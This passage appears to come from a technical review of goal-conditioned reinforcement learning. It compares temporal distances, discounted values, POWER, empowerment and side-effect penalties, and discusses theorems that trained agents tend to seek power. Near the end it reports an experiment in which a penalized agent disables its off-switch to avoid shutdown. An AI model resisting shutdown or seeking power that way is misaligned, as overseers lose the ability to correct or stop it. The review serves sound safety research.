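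This works because a small error in value changes a short distance much less than a long one. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the value of a 50-step hop changes its distance by about 0.16 steps. Even if all twenty hops on a 1,000-step route had this error in the same direction, the total would be off by about 3 steps, compared with 317 for a direct estimate whose value is 0.001 too high. In the researchers' networks, violations of the triangle inequality averaged at most 3.1 steps when all three distances were below τ, and between 575 and 588 steps over all triplets.

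They combined the search with HIQL, the two-level method described earlier. The last column of this table shows a search that used straight-line distance between body positions instead of learned values:

| Maze and data | HIQL alone | With search, learned distances | With search, straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant point maze, short runs | 0% | 81% | 83% |
| Giant ant maze, long runs | 65% | 66% | 61% |
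| Giant ant maze, short runs | 1% | 79% | 60% |
| Giant humanoid maze, long runs | 16% | 85% | 74% |
| Giant humanoid maze, short runs | 4% | 78% | 73% |

In three of these mazes, the network's long-range values were almost useless for guiding the agent, but its short-range values supported success rates near 80%. The last column suggests that most of the gain comes from splitting the route into short hops, since position alone works nearly as well in several mazes. Learned distances are more useful where position is a poor predictor of how long a move takes.

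The threshold τ and the recorded data now limit the range. The search needs recorded states between the start and the goal, close enough together for the policy to travel from one to the next. The search did not help with the object-moving tasks, where the test goals lay outside the recorded data.

### Capping the distance

A network can also learn to estimate the undiscounted number of steps, up to a fixed maximum. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) includes such a method mainly because its output is easy to interpret. The network outputs a value between −1 and 0, and multiplying its absolute value by the maximum task length gives the estimated number of steps. Each step lowers the value by 1 divided by that length, and training clips any target below −1 to −1.

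With a cap of 1,000 steps, one step of progress changes the output by 0.1% of its range at distances within the cap and has no effect at longer distances. The cap replaces the gradual loss of signal under discounting with a sharp cut-off. Errors can still accumulate because the cap does not shorten the chain of estimates.

A cap also keeps distances finite when the agent may fail, because a failed run counts as taking the maximum number of steps. For the policy that arrives in 5 steps with probability 0.8, a cap of 1,000 gives about 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 204 steps. Raising the cap increases this estimate, much as raising γ increases the discounted distance.

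The estimated distance can stay near its cap even when a task is complete. In one test, a robot moved a cube to its target, but the estimate stayed near the maximum throughout. The goal had also included the robot's exact joint positions and velocities, which the robot had not matched. When Vélez García and colleagues trained the network with goals that specified only some parts of the state, and then gave it a goal containing only the cube's position, the estimate fell as the cube approached its target.

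With goals that specified the full state, the capped method succeeded in 98% and 78% of attempts in two point mazes and 95% in an ant maze. A discounted method succeeded in 74%, 40% and 82% of attempts in the same mazes. On a task with several objects, the discounted method did better, with 70% success compared with 12% for the capped method. The two methods differ in more than the discount, so these results don't isolate its effect.

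## Power and goal-reaching values compared on one example

POWER averages optimal value over many reward functions, and a trained goal-conditioned network gives a value for any goal. Adding up the network's values over many goals might therefore seem a cheap way to estimate power. Three new starting states show that this depends on what each goal pays for:

```
A ──┬──> end
    └──> end

B ──> pass ──┬──> end
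             ├──> end
             └──> end

C ──> pass ──> pass ──> pass ──> pass ──> pass ──> end
```

The agent must leave a passing state at the next step and stays forever in any end state it enters. From A it picks one of two end states. From B it crosses one passing state and then picks one of three end states, and from C it has no choice.

POWER here assumes that rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first-arrival total is the sum of the optimal values for reaching every other state, with a reward of 1 on first arrival. The staying total instead uses a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and multiplies the sum by (1−γ).

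| Measure | State | Formula | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | A | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| | B | 1/2 + γ/4 | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.748 |
| | C | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First-arrival total | A | 2γ | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| | B | γ + 3γ² | 1.25 | 3.33 | 3.93 |
| | C | γ + γ² + … + γ⁶ | 0.98 | 4.22 | 5.79 |
| Staying total | A | 2γ | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| | B | γ + 2γ² | 1 | 2.52 | 2.95 |
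| | C | γ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

B scores higher than A on POWER once γ exceeds 2/3, on the first-arrival total once it exceeds 1/3, and on the staying total once it exceeds 1/2. So at γ = 0.6, A has more POWER, but B scores higher on both totals. C has the lowest POWER and the lowest staying total at every γ, but above γ ≈ 0.74 it has the highest first-arrival total.

### Visiting states and choosing between them

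As γ approaches 1, the first-arrival total approaches the number of other states the agent can visit, which is 2 from A, 4 from B and 6 from C. The staying total approaches the number of end states the agent can reach, which is 2 from A, 3 from B and 1 from C. POWER ranks the three states in the same order as the staying total.

Dividing the staying total by γ and by the number of states in the environment gives the POWER of A, B or C with a single random goal, as on the 3×3 grid earlier. The crossing points, 1/2 and 2/3, therefore differ only because the reward distributions differ. A third end state adds as much as a second when there is a single random goal. With uniform rewards, the second raises the expected best reward by 1/6 but the third by only 1/12, so B needs a higher γ to make up for its passing state.

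Other distributions move the crossing point further. If each state independently has reward 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, B overtakes A at γ = 1/(2−p), which is close to 1/2 when p is small and about 0.91 when p = 0.9.

In a deterministic environment, the first-arrival total is the decay centrality introduced earlier, with γ as the decay parameter. Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi (2016), in *Centrality Measures in Networks*, point out that this measure uses only the number of nodes at each distance. It therefore doesn't reflect whether the agent can stay in those states, or whether going to one rules out another. Suppose a state has two neighbours, and two more states lie one step beyond them. In the first layout, the agent can't stay at either neighbour, and each leads to its own end state, so there are two end states. In the second, one neighbour is an end state and the other leads to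 two more, so there are three. The first-arrival total is 2γ + 2γ² in both layouts, but POWER at γ = 1 is 2/3 in the first and 3/4 in the second.

This is the objection to reachability in the earlier version of Turner and colleagues' paper, and C is an extreme example. An agent in C will visit six states whatever it does, so the visits don't measure its control over the future.

The choice of goals can introduce the same problem into a measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) scores a person's power by how reliably they can attain each possible goal. Under its axioms, the score depends only on how many goals the person can attain at each level of reliability, and someone who can choose between k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. If the goals are final destinations, A scores 1 bit, B about 1.6 and C 0. If merely visiting a state counts as a goal,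 C has the highest score, about 2.6 bits, because all six of its visits are certain.

### When an agent is penalized for losing options

The difference matters if a designer uses one of these measures to make an agent cautious. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* penalizes the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with what the agent could have reached by doing nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead penalizes changes in the optimal values of a set of auxiliary reward functions.

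Suppose the agent waits at a Crossing from which it can enter A, B or C, which makes 16 states in all. With γ = 1 for reachability, and in the limit as γ approaches 1 for value (scaled by 1−γ, with uniform rewards), the penalties are:

| Move from Crossing | Lost reachability | Lost optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| To B | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| To C | 0.56 | 0.38 |

An agent penalized for lost reachability would prefer C, the corridor with no choices, because it cuts off the fewest states. An agent penalized for lost value would prefer B. The reachability paper suggests giving states different weights. A weight of zero for passing states would remove the preference for C, but someone would have to decide which states count as passing.

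The discount factor also changed behaviour in that paper's experiments. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a vase toward its end, where the vase will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The penalty compared the agent's situation with one where it had never acted, in which case the vase would have broken. With γ = 0.99 for reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. With γ = 1 and a penalty only for losses, it took the vase off and left it off the belt. Undiscounted reachability ignores any change the agent can reverse, so the agent had no penalty to remove by putting the vase back.

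### Empowerment and its fixed horizon

Empowerment is another task-independent measure of an agent's options. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that empowerment measures both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control.

In a deterministic environment that the agent observes fully, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after exactly n steps. C has 0 bits at every n, which fits its lack of choice. A has 1 bit at every n. B has 0 bits at n = 1 and about 1.6 bits from n = 2 onward, so increasing n from 1 to 2 reverses the ranking of A and B, whereas B's POWER rises smoothly with γ.

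Turner and colleagues object that the choice of empowerment's horizon, n, is arbitrary and doesn't account for the agent's discount factor. They also give a case where empowerment has no limit as n grows. The same happens in a hall with two side rooms if the agent has to keep moving and each room leads only back to the hall. Starting in the hall, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment when n is odd and 0 when n is even. Its POWER with uniform rewards tends to 7/12 as the discount factor approaches 1.

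Their other objection is that empowerment looks at a single moment. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and then one of two gardens, where it stays. In one layout each room opens onto both gardens, and in the other each room opens onto a different garden. Empowerment is 1 bit in both layouts at every n. But only the first layout lets the agent combine the better room with the better garden, and at γ = 0.5 with uniform rewards its POWER is 0.667, compared with 0.617 for the second. (As γ approaches 1 this gap closes too, because the step spent in the room stops mattering.)

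Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could be fixed, perhaps by measuring how actions influence whole trajectories. The reachability paper notes that empowerment also may not change if the agent destroys one option and creates another, for example by replacing a dish of sushi with a vase. This limitation is harder to fix, and POWER shares it when rewards are independent and identically distributed, because POWER then depends on the structure of the options and not on which states they contain.

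### Why temporal distances cannot simply be averaged

Temporal distances seem easier to interpret than discounted values, but their average is infinite if even one goal is unreachable. In the 16-state environment, the average is infinite from A, B and C.

Leaving out unreachable goals creates a new problem. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, warn that this seemingly harmless repair to a distance-based score strongly favours nodes connected to few others. They discuss two alternatives. Lin's index squares the number of connected nodes, including the node itself, and divides by the sum of the distances. Harmonic centrality, which they recommend, adds up 1/d, so an infinite distance contributes zero. Applied to distances from each starting state, these repairs disagree:

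| Summary of distances | A | B | C | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all goals | infinite | infinite | infinite | none |
| Average over reachable goals | 1 | 1.75 | 3.5 | A |
| Average with a cap of 1,000 steps | 867 | 734 | 601 | C |
| Lin's index (higher is better) | 4.5 | 3.57 | 2.33 | A |
| Harmonic centrality (higher is better) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.45 | B |

Averaging over reachable goals would give A and a state with a single adjacent dead end the same score. With a cap, the average depends almost entirely on the number of unreachable goals, so it favours C for the same reason the first-arrival total does near γ = 1.

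Harmonic centrality is the first-arrival total divided by γ, averaged with equal weight over all discount factors between 0 and 1, because the average of γ^(d−1) over that range is 1/d. It avoids the choice of a single γ, but it still includes passing states, which is why C's score is so close to B's.

### Agents that do not act optimally

All the values so far assume that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. The version of POWER mentioned earlier covers agents that don't, using the policies an agent knows how to produce. Turner and colleagues define it through a policy-generating function, which takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns the policy the agent would follow.

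The discount factor now helps determine the policy as well as weighting the rewards, so this version of POWER can jump as γ changes. Optimal POWER is continuous in γ even where the best policy changes, because the old and new policies are equally good at the switch. An imperfect agent's old and new policies may not be. Suppose training succeeds for γ up to 0.995 and fails above it, leaving an agent that picks among the end states at random. At B, its POWER rises to 0.749 and then drops immediately to 0.5, while optimal POWER continues toward 0.75.

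*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) applies a similar idea to people who share an environment with a robot. It measures a person's ability to reach a goal as the probability of reaching it, given the robot's actual policy and a model of how the people behave. A route the person would never find therefore adds little to their power.

#### Decisions that can be redirected

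Some of the power-seeking results also hold without assuming optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces that assumption with a condition called retargetability. A decision procedure takes some parameters, such as a reward function, and returns probabilities over outcomes. It is retargetable from a set of outcomes X to a set Y if one fixed permutation turns every parameter setting that favours X into one that favours Y. In every orbit, at least as many settings then favour Y as favour X. If n permutations work and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour Y as favour X.

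The simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. If the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, an agent that maximises utility dies in two of the six possible orders and survives in the other four. A procedure can be retargetable without maximising utility. One that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is retargetable, but one that always chooses death is not.

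For trained agents, the condition depends on what the agent can discover during training. Turner and Tadepalli consider the game Montezuma's Revenge, with rewards based on the items the agent holds at the end. The learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no change of rewards can redirect it to other rooms. If an algorithm can explore three more rooms but stays in the first because the key there has a higher reward than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two rewards sends it out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. The examples make the claim about retargetability plausible, but they are worked arguments about a game rather than measurements of trained agents.

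*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) criticises the power-seeking theorems, including these, for assuming that agents maximise, or were trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. This is a fair description of the original theorems, but it fits the retargetability theorem less well, because that theorem's parameters need not be rewards and the analysis of Montezuma's Revenge is based on the screen after 1,000 steps, without discounting.

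Discounting could still limit retargetability in practice, although Turner and Tadepalli don't discuss this. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away barely affects learned values, so moving it to a different distant state will probably leave the learned behaviour unchanged. The training process would then be retargetable among nearby outcomes but not distant ones.

### What an average of learned values would reflect

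An average of learned goal values may mostly reflect nearby options even when γ looks high, for two separate reasons. This is an inference from the earlier results on learning, not an experimental finding.

One reason applies even to exact values. Suppose every arrow in the diagram takes 100 steps, and only the states shown count as goals. At γ = 0.99, each arrow then multiplies the value by 0.366, so the first-arrival totals are 0.73 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.58 for C. A discount factor of 0.99 is far from the limit in this environment, and C no longer ranks first despite its long list of states.

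The other reason is learning error. B's narrow lead over A depends on the three end states 200 steps away. If the network underestimates their values by more than 9% and estimates the nearer ones correctly, A scores higher. Raising γ to 0.999 widens B's lead to 3.36 against 1.81, and only an underestimate of more than 63% would reverse it. But a higher γ doesn't make up for routes missing from the data. If the recorded runs connect B to only one of its three end states and the network gives the other two a value near zero, B's total falls to 1.72, below A's 1.81.

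Averaging reduces errors that are independent across goals. With 1,000 goals and a typical error of 0.1, the average is off by only about 0.003. Averaging doesn't reduce errors in the same direction, such as a tendency to undervalue all distant goals. Unreachable goals are a particular risk because their true value is 0, so a network that can only output values between 0 and 1 can only overestimate them. An average error of 0.01 over 1,000 unreachable goals adds 10 to the total, which is more than the first-arrival total of A, B or C.

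No published experiment appears to average learned goal-conditioned values at several discount factors and compare the results with exact POWER. The closest evidence comes from *Conservative Agency*, in which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used Q-learning to estimate values for 30 randomly generated reward functions in small grid environments, and penalized the agent for actions that changed those values. At low γ, the values were so sensitive to the agent's immediate surroundings that ordinary movement incurred a substantial penalty. In a test where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, the best γ was about 0.996. Performance got worse closer to 1, which they attribute to needing more experience to learn the values.

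Another test exposed a problem that more experience would not solve. The agent would be shut down unless it disabled an off-switch within two steps. In the worked example, disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, although the full difference between staying on and being shut down is 1/(1−γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. Optimal values are calculated as if an agent that waits now will disable the switch at the next step, so it seems to lose almost nothing by waiting. The version that compared values after a single action disabled the switch, while a version that compared them after several further steps of doing nothing left it alone.

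These experiments support the claims that a low γ ties learned values to nearby states and that values become harder to learn as γ approaches 1. They are weaker evidence about networks, because the agents stored a separate value for every state and action and didn't need to generalise. The experiments also scored the agents' behaviour, not the accuracy of the learned values, so the decline in scores near γ = 1 doesn't show whether nearby or distant options dominated the average.
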